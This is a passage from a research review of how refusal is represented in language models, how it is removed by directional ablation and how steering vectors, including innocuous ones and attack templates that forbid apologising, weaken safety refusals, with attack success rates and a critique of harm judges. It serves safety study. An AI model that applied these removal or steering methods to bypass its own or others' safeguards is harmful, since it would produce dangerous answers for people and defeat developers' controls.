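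They compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last marker. The most informative requests were the ones that the model handled wrongly:

| Request | Activations at the end of the instruction resemble | Activations at the last marker resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

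Activations at the earlier position group by whether the prompt is harmful, while those at the later one group by whether the model is about to refuse. The difference between the group means gives a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers separated their effects by describing a request to the model and asking whether the request could cause harm. The permitted answers were "Certainly" and "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, subtracting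 the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction also changed it to "No".

The refusal direction seems to promote refusal words regardless of the question. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post about the paper, a reader objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly, and suggested studying whether models have any representation of declining to answer.

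Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal hardly changed. A model can therefore stop refusing a request and still represent it as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation with a role-play jailbreak, which suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. A second jailbreak, which disguises the request as code, suppressed both signals.

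Translation can have a similar effect. In *Minionese* (2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 96% of harmful requests in Swahili. A simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless Swahili requests from the model's activations. But the researchers trained a separate classifier for each language, so the result shows that the activations contained information about harmfulness, but not whether the model used it.

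With ordinary rewording, the harmfulness and refusal signals seem to fall together. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests, each in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. In 344 cases, the model refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. In those cases, the harmfulness reading dropped by 3.8 standard deviations, measured against ordinary requests, and the refusal reading also fell. The model apparently represented the softer versions as less harmful, rather than representing the harm and answering anyway.

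The harmfulness direction also has a measurement problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the final token of the instruction explained the harmfulness readings in 71 of 75 pretraining runs. If harmful and harmless instructions in a dataset tend to end differently, a direction computed at that token can reflect the ending as well as the harmfulness.

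### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides danger. In February 2026, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. Some kinds concerned crime, hate speech or unqualified professional advice. Others concerned requests that lacked necessary information, assumed the model was human or needed abilities it did not have. One set contained harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each kind, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 requests that called for refusal and 32 that did not.

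The table gives some of the cosine similarities for Gemma 2 9B.

| | Hate speech | Harmless but dangerous-sounding | Missing information | Treats model as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Hate speech | | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding | | | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Missing information | | | | 0.46 |

Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions from fresh samples of the same kind had similarities of about 0.95 or more. Most of the 11 directions also share one set of harmless requests, which if anything makes them look more alike.

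Although the directions differ geometrically, adding any of them had much the same effect on whether the models refused. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones with each of the 11 directions. Because almost all of these rates were near 100%, lower strengths give a more informative comparison. At a lower strength, the direction from requests that treat the model as human led Gemma to refuse 100% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The crime direction produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal at half that strength, with rates of 98% and 66%.

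The directions did change the reasons models gave for refusing. With the treats-model-as-human direction, all of Gemma's sampled refusals cited its limits as an AI, while 88% of those with the crime direction cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3, where the treats-model-as-human direction most often produced safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar effect for two broader types of refusal. One direction produced more refusals that cited a lack of knowledge, and the other produced more that cited safety.

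Both sides of the dispute can cite the February study. Defenders of a single direction can point out that all 11 vectors work like one control, so they presumably share a component that determines whether the model refuses. Opponents can reply that the vectors are stable and distinct, and that they lead to different kinds of refusal. Adding vectors cannot settle this, because separate signals that feed into one final decision would produce the same results as a shared component. Both sides also assume that a difference in means mainly measures refusal.

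### What the difference of means captures

The usual contrast is between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so the two groups differ in harmfulness as well as refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also compared harmless requests that Gemma wrongly refused with harmless ones it answered. Neither group is harmful, so this contrast should better isolate refusal. The direction from this contrast had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual one.

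Either the usual direction contains much besides refusal, or wrongful refusals work differently from refusals of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations for wrongly refused requests vary along more dimensions than those for refused harmful ones, which gives some support to the second possibility. The low similarity also fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of refusal look alike at the last marker, although they studied other models.

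The direction may also reflect topic, since harmful requests tend to concern weapons, drugs or hacking, while the harmless ones in standard datasets often concern cooking or travel. Successful ablation does not rule this out. Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones by 3 along a topic axis and by 1 along a refusal axis. The difference in means is $(3, 1)$, which points mostly along the topic axis. But removing this direction from an activation of $(3, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0)$, so the refusal component disappears too.

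In this example, deleting the pure refusal direction $(0, 1)$ would work just as well. Petrov tried something close to that in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (March 2026). He sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and contrasted each category with harmless prompts on the same subject, for example hacking with defensive cybersecurity. He tested the directions on Qwen 3.5 2B, which refused all ten test prompts before any edit. Directions from the usual unmatched contrast eliminated refusals when he edited any one of six layers. With topic-matched directions, the model always refused at least nine of the ten prompts.

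Petrov attributes this result to the matched differences being about a tenth as long as the unmatched ones, too short for the edit to have much effect. Yet the standard ablation formula first scales the vector to length 1, so its original length should not matter. Without that scaling, the weight edit shrinks with the square of the length, so a vector a tenth as long has a hundredth of the effect. Petrov does not report testing rescaled matched vectors, which would show whether length was the problem.

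Alternatively, the dangerous subject itself may help trigger refusal, so a contrast that removes the subject would also remove part of the cause. Foo and Lee's result with speech models also suggests this, since using more natural harmless prompts greatly weakened the direction they extracted but did not make it useless. Petrov's experiment does little to settle the question because it used one small model with an unusual architecture and only ten test prompts.

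A November 2026 experiment suggests that the difference in means captures more than topic. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each as an open question and as a multiple-choice question that required a single-letter answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. It chose the right letter about as often for questions it had refused in open form as for those it had answered.

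For the open questions that Llama refused most often, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. For the multiple-choice versions it was under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Both versions had the same subject, so the similarity must depend on more than the subject. The instruction to reply with only a letter caused the difference. With the answer options already in the prompt, adding this instruction lowered the probability of a refusal's usual first word from about 0.5 to 0.05.

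In Llama, disabling ten attention heads that promote the answer letter in multiple-choice questions raised the refusal word's probability from below 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads did almost nothing. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, though these heads account for only part of the effect. In Qwen3-8B the evidence was weaker, and disabling heads did not restore refusals. The results fit the idea that models encode harm and refusal separately, but the researchers measured only the refusal direction, so it is unclear whether Llama still represented the questions as harmful.

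### What each account predicts about removal

The claim that refusal lies along one direction holds up fairly well for safety refusals, the kind that matter to someone seeking harmful answers, but it is false for other kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested deleting a direction derived from safety refusals. In Gemma, refusals of requests about crime and hate speech fell to zero, but the model still declined 34% to 45% of requests that lacked information, treated it as human or needed abilities it did not have. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that one dimension was enough to control safety refusals in two small models, but five were not enough to control refusals in general.

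If the cone account is right, deleting several independent directions should remove more refusals than deleting one. Wollschläger and colleagues confirmed this in Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rate rose with each added direction, and with four it exceeded the rate from deleting the ordinary difference in means. Deleting several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain, so the number of vectors deleted does not by itself explain the improvement. The result supports the idea that refusal has several separate inputs, though these could still feed a single final decision.

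If each kind of refusal has its own direction plus a shared core, deleting one kind's direction should mainly affect that kind, and deleting a direction built from all kinds should affect refusals broadly. The results in Gemma fit the first prediction poorly. Seven of the 11 directions came from safety and content-policy requests, but deleting any one of them removed at most 18% of refusals in that group.

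The second prediction has less support than the February study's main results suggest. In those results, a mixed direction removed 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models. According to the appendix, the figures for Gemma and Llama are the best of five samples from a specially filtered set of prompts, and Qwen's comes from prompts in a single dataset. Directions built from equal numbers of prompts of all 11 kinds removed 35% to 46% on average. A direction built from a different sample of the dataset behind Qwen's best result removed only 12.5%. Because the results depend so heavily on which few dozen prompts are averaged, they are weak evidence for any particular geometry.

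If models encode harm and refusal separately, deleting the refusal direction should leave a model able to recognise harmful requests. The evidence so far is indirect and comes from experiments with fine-tuned models, jailbreaks and added vectors. A more direct test would be to ask an ablated model whether the requests it now answers could cause harm.

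## How adding steering vectors can weaken or reverse safety behaviour

A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Subtracting the refusal direction is one example of steering, but most steering vectors have other purposes, such as making a model more truthful or having it answer in a particular format. Since 2025, several groups have found that vectors made for harmless purposes can also weaken refusals. Developers who steer their own models may therefore weaken the models' safety behaviour by accident.

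### Building and adding a vector

As Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) recount in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, a method from 2020 adjusted a model's activations with the help of a separate classifier. Later researchers took a more direct approach, running the model on contrasting examples and using the difference between its activations. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which works this way. In 2024 Rimsky and colleagues published contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over many pairs of examples, and applied it to Llama 2.

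Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), who examined the safety of this second method in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, start from multiple-choice questions. Each question $p$ has one answer that shows a trait such as sycophancy ($y_+$) and one that shows its opposite ($y_-$). They run the model on the question with each answer's letter appended, and record the activation $h_\ell$ at that letter in layer $\ell$. The steering vector is the average difference over the set of questions $D$:

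$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in D}\big[h_\ell(p,y_+) - h_\ell(p,y_-)\big]$$

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, so the subtraction cancels most of what the question is about. While the model generates text, the software adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at that layer:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + m\,v_\ell$$

The multiplier $m$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative $m$ pushes the model away from the trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that ten examples are enough to find a usable direction, and that a hundred or more reduce the noise and allow stronger steering before the text becomes incoherent.

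Directional ablation always sets an activation's component along the chosen direction to zero. Adding a steering vector instead shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the request, and doubling $m$ doubles the shift. The vector can also be subtracted to shift activations the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which constructs vectors to make models safer, warns that reversing their sign may make models less safe.

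*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) tests the effect of reversing the sign of an ordinary contrastive vector. Counting partial answers, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 68% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 33%. The paper also introduces a cleaned version of the vector that steered better in the intended direction. Reversing this version increased the rates to 80% and 40%. The samples were small (50 requests for Qwen and 100 for Llama), but the result makes sense because a vector that controls behaviour more precisely should work better in both directions.

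If the only aim is to stop refusals, ablation seems to work better than adding a vector. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five methods on three small models and found that two forms of ablation were the most consistently effective at suppressing refusal. The comparison is not entirely like for like, because their version of contrastive activation addition changed one layer while standard ablation changed all of them. They also discarded settings that altered the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, which limits how strongly an additive method can steer.

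### Vectors made for harmless purposes

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) first tested random steering vectors. They added each of 1,000 random vectors at a middle layer of three aligned models and asked the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The unsteered models complied with none of them. With a random vector, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, and Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1% at this strength, so the vectors had not simply broken the model.

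The researchers then tried directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, and developers use them to control style or subject. Across all the requests, adding these features to Llama produced harmful answers about as often as adding random vectors did. Some of the features most effective at producing harmful answers had innocuous labels, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options".

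Steering with 817 of 1,000 features produced a harmful answer to at least one of 100 requests. This adds little to the average success rate of 4.6%, because if every feature had that chance on each request, about 99% of them would succeed at least once. The more useful finding is that success was hard to predict. The most effective feature worked on 35 requests, and a feature that worked in one category of harm was often no more likely than others to work in another. A developer therefore can't screen features by testing each on a few harmful requests.

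In *Steering Externalities* (February 2026), Xiong, He and colleagues studied two vectors that a developer might deploy. The first, meant to reduce over-refusal, came from contrasting the openings of refusals with the openings of helpful replies, all to harmless instructions. It cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless instructions from 18% to 1%, but it also raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate on 400 harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The rise is unsurprising because the vector is a refusal vector with its sign flipped.

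The second vector is a better test because the contrast used to build it does not concern safety. Xiong and colleagues computed it from the difference in activations between queries with and without an added instruction to reply in JSON, a structured data format. Steering with it still raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%. Both vectors also made the model more vulnerable to automated attacks that rewrite a request repeatedly until it succeeds. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B in per cent.

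| Automated attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77 | 95 | 89 |
| PAIR | 50 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| TAP | 50 | 20 | 34 | 26 |

The increases for the JSON vector amount to two or three extra answers on 50 requests, so only the first row is good evidence that it helps attackers.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the effect to the first few tokens of the reply, where the steered and unsteered models' predictions differed most and where an aligned model normally begins its refusal. An opening bracket takes the place of the apology that would begin a refusal. Similarly, Epifantsev and colleagues found that an instruction to answer with a single letter suppresses refusals.

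They also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, 61% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58% with the JSON vector. The plot is only weak evidence for this argument, because the plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances, and because the two shares are nearly equal even though the compliance vector weakened refusals much more.

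### The audit of six models

In a March 2026 audit, Li and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built contrastive vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and measured their effects on JailbreakBench. In their main example, steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple attack template to the prompt raised it to 80%. One such template forbids the model to apologise or refuse, and another dictates the first sentence of its reply.

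The 42% is far from typical. Li and colleagues found that, without an attack template, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. For Qwen 14B, the average change over all traits and strengths was 3.3 points, compared with 20.6 points when the prompt specified the first sentence. The audit is stronger evidence that steering amplifies other attacks than that it overcomes refusals on its own.

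Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, which fits the idea that these traits make a model more compliant. Steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it, though the second vector also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect on safety, so Li and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation.

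### Overlap with the refusal direction

They propose that a steering vector affects safety because part of it lies along the refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's component along that direction exceeds 3, a plain harmful request produces a component of 4.6, and an attack template alone lowers the component by 1. At full strength, a steering vector of length 12 with a cosine similarity of −0.2 to the refusal direction changes the component by $12 \times (-0.2) = -2.4$.

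| Component along the refusal direction | No steering | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Same request with attack template | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The template and half-strength steering each fail alone, but together they bring the component below 3. This would explain why modest steering has a much larger effect when combined with a weak prompt attack.

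The audit's data fit this account well in one respect. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured its cosine similarity with the refusal direction and how quickly the attack success rate rose with the multiplier. When the prompt dictated the first sentence, the two measures had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no clear relationship. Judging by the reported significance levels, each correlation rests on only about nine vectors, but five models are unlikely to agree so closely by chance.

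To test whether the overlap causes the effect, they removed it from the steering vector before adding the vector to the model:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v^{\top}\hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $v^{\perp}$ is the steering vector with its refusal component removed. The model's own refusal component stays in place. If the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction were the only cause, steering with $v^{\perp}$ should leave safety unchanged. In the five larger models, removing the overlap reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%. For Qwen 14B with a dictated first sentence, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

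A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts most of the differences between vectors, but deleting the overlap undoes only about a fifth of the change in safety behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or because later layers rebuild the missing component. Vectors that overlap with the refusal direction may also overlap with other directions that matter more. If so, the overlap would predict the risk well but cause only a small part of it.

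Korznikov and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. They found that the similarity between their harmful autoencoder features and a known refusal direction was close to zero, so they reject overlap as the explanation. An unrelated vector may instead weaken the refusal signal through rescaling. Many models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to the next block. Adding a perpendicular vector three-quarters as long as the activation makes the sum 1.25 times as long, and the rescaling then shrinks every original component to 80% of its size. In the toy example, 4.6 would become about 3.7, which is still a refusal but closer to the threshold.

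Another of their experiments suggests that the random vectors may share some direction after all. They averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model answer the same harmful request, then tested the average on the other 99 requests. It raised compliance about fourfold across the models, and from 5.7% to 63.4% for Falcon3-7B, although it did worse than single random vectors on Qwen2.5-32B. Averaging keeps what the vectors have in common and cancels much of the rest. If each of the 20 vectors has a similarity of −0.02 with some direction but is otherwise random, their average has a similarity of about $-0.02 \times \sqrt{20} = -0.09$ after rescaling to the original length. An overlap with the refusal direction, or with something else that refusals depend on, could therefore be too small to notice in one vector but substantial in the average.

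### Separating the safety cost from the intended effect

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (August 2026) used gradient descent to learn which direction to remove from the steering vector, rather than assuming it was the refusal direction. They kept the model's weights fixed. With its component along the learned direction removed, the steering vector had to leave the model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as it was without steering. It also had to preserve the intended change in behaviour and avoid adding refusals of harmless requests.

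Vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) were tested on plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The table gives average attack success rates as percentages.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
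| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction again helped only a little, while removing the learned direction brought attack success close to or below the unsteered rate. The repair also worked against three automated attacks that Li and Kasneci left out of the training. The repaired vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on Qwen 14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. Much of the loss of safety is therefore avoidable, at least for these three traits.

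The results do not quite show that a vector's useful and harmful parts are separate. On both Qwen models, attack success fell below the unsteered rate, so the repaired vectors must themselves have made the models more cautious. The training objective rewards this because it keeps improving as refusals become more likely. For one Llama vector, dropping the requirements about intended behaviour and harmless requests raised false refusals by 50 percentage points. The separation depends on those two requirements, and Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as closely entangled with the useful ones. Removing two directions instead of one from a Qwen 7B vector made the model slightly safer but cut the intended effect by more than half.

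Their measurements also suggest that overlap with a single refusal direction does not fully explain the effect. If a vector weakens refusals because it points away from the refusal direction, subtracting it should strengthen them. The Qwen models mostly behaved this way, but on Llama, both adding and subtracting the vectors weakened refusals under several attacks. One automated attack's success rate rose by 29.9 points at the largest positive strength and by 23.6 points at the largest negative strength. Without any attack, the pooled increase for Qwen 14B never exceeded 5.2 points, which is another reason to treat the audit's jump from 4% to 42% as exceptional.

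Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler repair by including harmful prompts in the data used to build the compliance vector. In preliminary tests, the new vector weakened safety less and remained useful. Either repair helps developers who want to steer a model and keep its refusals intact, but people who want harmful answers have no reason to use it.

### Misalignment from a narrow vector

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether a vector from one narrow kind of bad behaviour could do the same. They fine-tuned copies of six aligned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran each copy and its original on the same coding requests, and averaged the difference in activations. They then added this average difference to each original model's activations while it processed the prompt and wrote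 the first few tokens.

The table gives the share of 300 harmful requests that received an answer both coherent and rated maximally harmful, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
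| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The harmful answers covered subjects far from programming, including fraud, malware and political campaigning. Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice also raised the rate of harmful answers from Qwen3.5-27B. The steered models' answers were more usable than those of the fine-tuned models because they contained less irrelevant code.

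Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from. But the comparison makes steering look worse because they added the difference at several times its natural size, which pushes the model past the fine-tuned copy, much as Goodfire's amplification of logits did. The results also vary more than the table shows. On a second set of 313 requests, the paper reports 23.3% for the steered Qwen3.5-27B in one place and 33.6% in another, for what appear to be the same strength and layers. The fine-tuned copy scored 19.8% on that set, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

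As with emulated disalignment, stronger steering worked only up to a point. In a test on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 0.3% at the weakest setting to 37.4%, then fell to zero at the strongest. The drop to zero reflects a loss of coherence rather than safer behaviour, since only 4 of 313 replies at that setting were coherent.

As a control, Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with secure code. The resulting vector produced no harmful answers, and almost all replies were coherent, which makes it less likely that any large disturbance to the activations would have had the same effect as the insecure-code vector. However, the model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 15% of the 300 requests, so its average activation difference had not captured everything that fine-tuning changed. The secure-code vector also wasn't rescaled to the length of the insecure-code vector, which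 may explain part of the difference in results.

### Removal or reversal

These experiments show that steering can remove safety behaviour, but none shows that it can reverse it, which would mean making a model more harmful than it was before safety training. Cao and colleagues use "base model" to mean the aligned model before they fine-tuned it on insecure code, so their comparison shows only that steering made an aligned model worse. The audit and the other studies of harmless vectors also compare steered models with unsteered aligned ones.

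Cao and colleagues tested their steered models on direct requests for harm, where a model can score highly just by ceasing to refuse. But emergent misalignment originally referred to harmful replies to open-ended questions, and they note that models showing it may still refuse direct requests. Arditi and colleagues' ablated Qwen models had already reached attack success rates of about 75% or more on another set of harmful requests, without any fine-tuning. The models and judges differ too much for a close comparison, but there is little sign that the insecure-code vector stops refusals better than ablation does.

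Steering could also introduce a harmful tendency where there was no refusal to remove, which deleting the refusal direction cannot do. *What Can We Actually Steer?* lists hallucination, deception and power-seeking among the easiest behaviours to amplify. Cao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dunefsky and Cohan in which vectors trained to elicit vulnerable code drew harmful replies to unrelated open-ended prompts. This is closer to reversal, though a pretrained model may also give some harmful replies to such prompts. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare the steered model with the true base model on innocent requests, as Zhou and colleagues did for emulated disalignment.

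## What the altered models lose, and how harm is measured

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 harmful requests. A judge finds harmful content in 60 of the answers, and an expert finds only 20 accurate enough to be useful. Three studies of this model could report success rates of 95%, 60% and 20%, depending on whether they counted replies that did not refuse, replies with harmful content or replies that would work. Most published attack success rates count non-refusals or harmful content. How much they overstate the share of replies that would work depends on what mistakes the judges make and on how the alteration affects the model's other abilities.

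### How judges score a reply

Keyword matching counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while classifier models and human raters judge whether the content is harmful. The table shows how these methods, and an expert who checks whether the answer is right, would typically score five replies to a harmful request.

| Reply | Keyword matching | Harm classifier or rater | Expert check |
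|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Meaningless or repetitive text | Success | Usually failure | Failure |
| Eager opening with no substance after it | Success | Either | Failure |
| Fluent instructions with a fatal error | Success | Success | Failure |
| Accurate instructions after a warning | Often failure | Success | Success |

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two automated judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators. A GPT-4 judge agreed with the experts on 92% of replies and a keyword judge on 62%. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes, but the keyword judge also counted 53.2% of the failures as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. At these error rates, keyword matching overstates the success of weak attacks the most. An attack that works 20% of the time would score about 60% ($0.2 \times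 0.868 + 0.8 \times 0.532$), while one that works 80% of the time would score 80%.

Matching refusal markers can also undercount answers. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) used a list of markers that included "illegal" and "unethical". The list counted 72.2% of 900 replies as answers, while a classifier trained to recognise refusals counted 95.7%. Most of the disagreements involved replies that gave a disclaimer and then answered. The two findings are compatible, because the annotators in the first study judged whether a reply was harmful, while Young's classifier detected only whether it was a refusal.

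Different classifiers also give different results for the same replies. For a November 2026 study of successive model releases, Young gave 972 harmful prompts to 42 models with their refusals ablated and ran two classifiers on the replies. Depending on the model, the classifier from the HarmBench test set labelled 48.1% to 88.8% of the non-refusals harmful, while WildGuard labelled 15.8% to 75.9% harmful. Scoring harmful content instead of refusal left the pooled conclusions unchanged, but it changed the sign or statistical significance of five or six of the 21 comparisons between individual older and newer models.

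*MultiBreak* (2026) reports a gap of about 30% between the success rates that two recent safety classifiers gave for the same models. *ShallowDefend* reports only moderate correlations between judges on individual replies, even between judges of the same style. Disguised requests seem to increase the disagreement. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tests seven judges on Chinese-language questions in seven categories. On plainly worded questions, the judges usually conflicted with the reference labels less than 8% of the time. After the researchers rewrote the questions to disguise them, six of the judges had conflict rates between 14.2% and 23.6% in every category. Some of these conflicts may be errors in the reference labels, which came partly from models, with experts checking samples.

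Human raters are more consistent, at least when they only have to decide whether a jailbreak worked. The three experts who labelled replies for *JailbreakBench* (2024) agreed about 95% of the time. Human ratings can also cast doubt on an automated result. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge had found o1 significantly more robust (p ≈ 0.004), but human raters gave the two models safety scores of 0.92 and 0.90, a difference smaller than its standard error of 0.023.

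Neither kind of judge can reliably determine whether dangerous instructions would work. The GPT-4 judge in the August 2026 comparison had instructions to consider accuracy as well as clarity and detail, but its prompt contained no correct answer to check against, so a fluent but wrong answer can score as highly as a correct one.

### Side effects of removing refusal

Removing a model's refusals could also make it worse at other tasks. Arditi and colleagues tested the original and edited models on standard benchmarks and found little damage. In the largest model from each of five families, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on MMLU and 1.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

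The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Most drops were individually within the margin of error, but all five scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance. Some of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where an aligned model may hedge or give no definite answer. The edited models may have lost some of this caution but kept the underlying knowledge. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found the same drop after fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards.

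Cruder or unlucky edits can do more harm. Young's 2025 comparison covered 16 models, but for half of them it recorded only which tools would run. The before-and-after test scores come from three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Mistral-7B hardly changed under any of three methods. Yi-1.5-9B scored 70.9% on GSM8K before editing, 52.1% after one method and 72.4% after another. The standard error was about 1.3 points, so the drop is real, though it comes from a single run.

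Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some of the same circuitry, but another method removed refusals from Yi without any loss in maths, which would be odd if they do. However, Young reported how many refusals remained for only one of the methods, so the gentler results could come from weaker edits. Across eight models edited with that method, those that still refused most often also had the largest shifts in their predictions on harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.87), so resistance to removal was associated with more collateral damage.

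Standard tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they can miss changes in disposition. A July 2026 experiment used 21,600 stock forecasts to look for such changes. Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each predicted whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall each week for 18 weeks. Nothing in the task prompted a refusal, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect of abliteration.

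The abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also wrote longer justifications for their forecasts and used fewer words of uncertainty when they had to criticise their own reasoning. The deleted direction may carry some general caution as well as refusal. The models' stated confidence fits that idea less well, since it fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. None of the models showed any skill at forecasting, so the experiment cannot show whether the altered models made worse decisions.

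The experiment also revealed two accidental differences between original and altered copies. The two models in one pair had been compressed with different software, and one altered model came with an outdated chat template that garbled its prompts. In a less careful comparison, either fault could be mistaken for an effect of removing refusals.

Some altered models also go along with requests they can't fulfil. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares models that lost their refusals through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on examples or abliteration. The models altered by reinforcement learning complied whether or not they could do what was asked, and almost always made up an answer when asked about things that do not exist. Fine-tuned models often made up answers too. Abliterated models stayed closer to the originals, though this varied by model. A keyword judge would count all these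 made-up answers as successful.

### Willing but not always able

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure correctness without experts in dangerous subjects. They took questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse them. They then broke the refusals with eight kinds of attack and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

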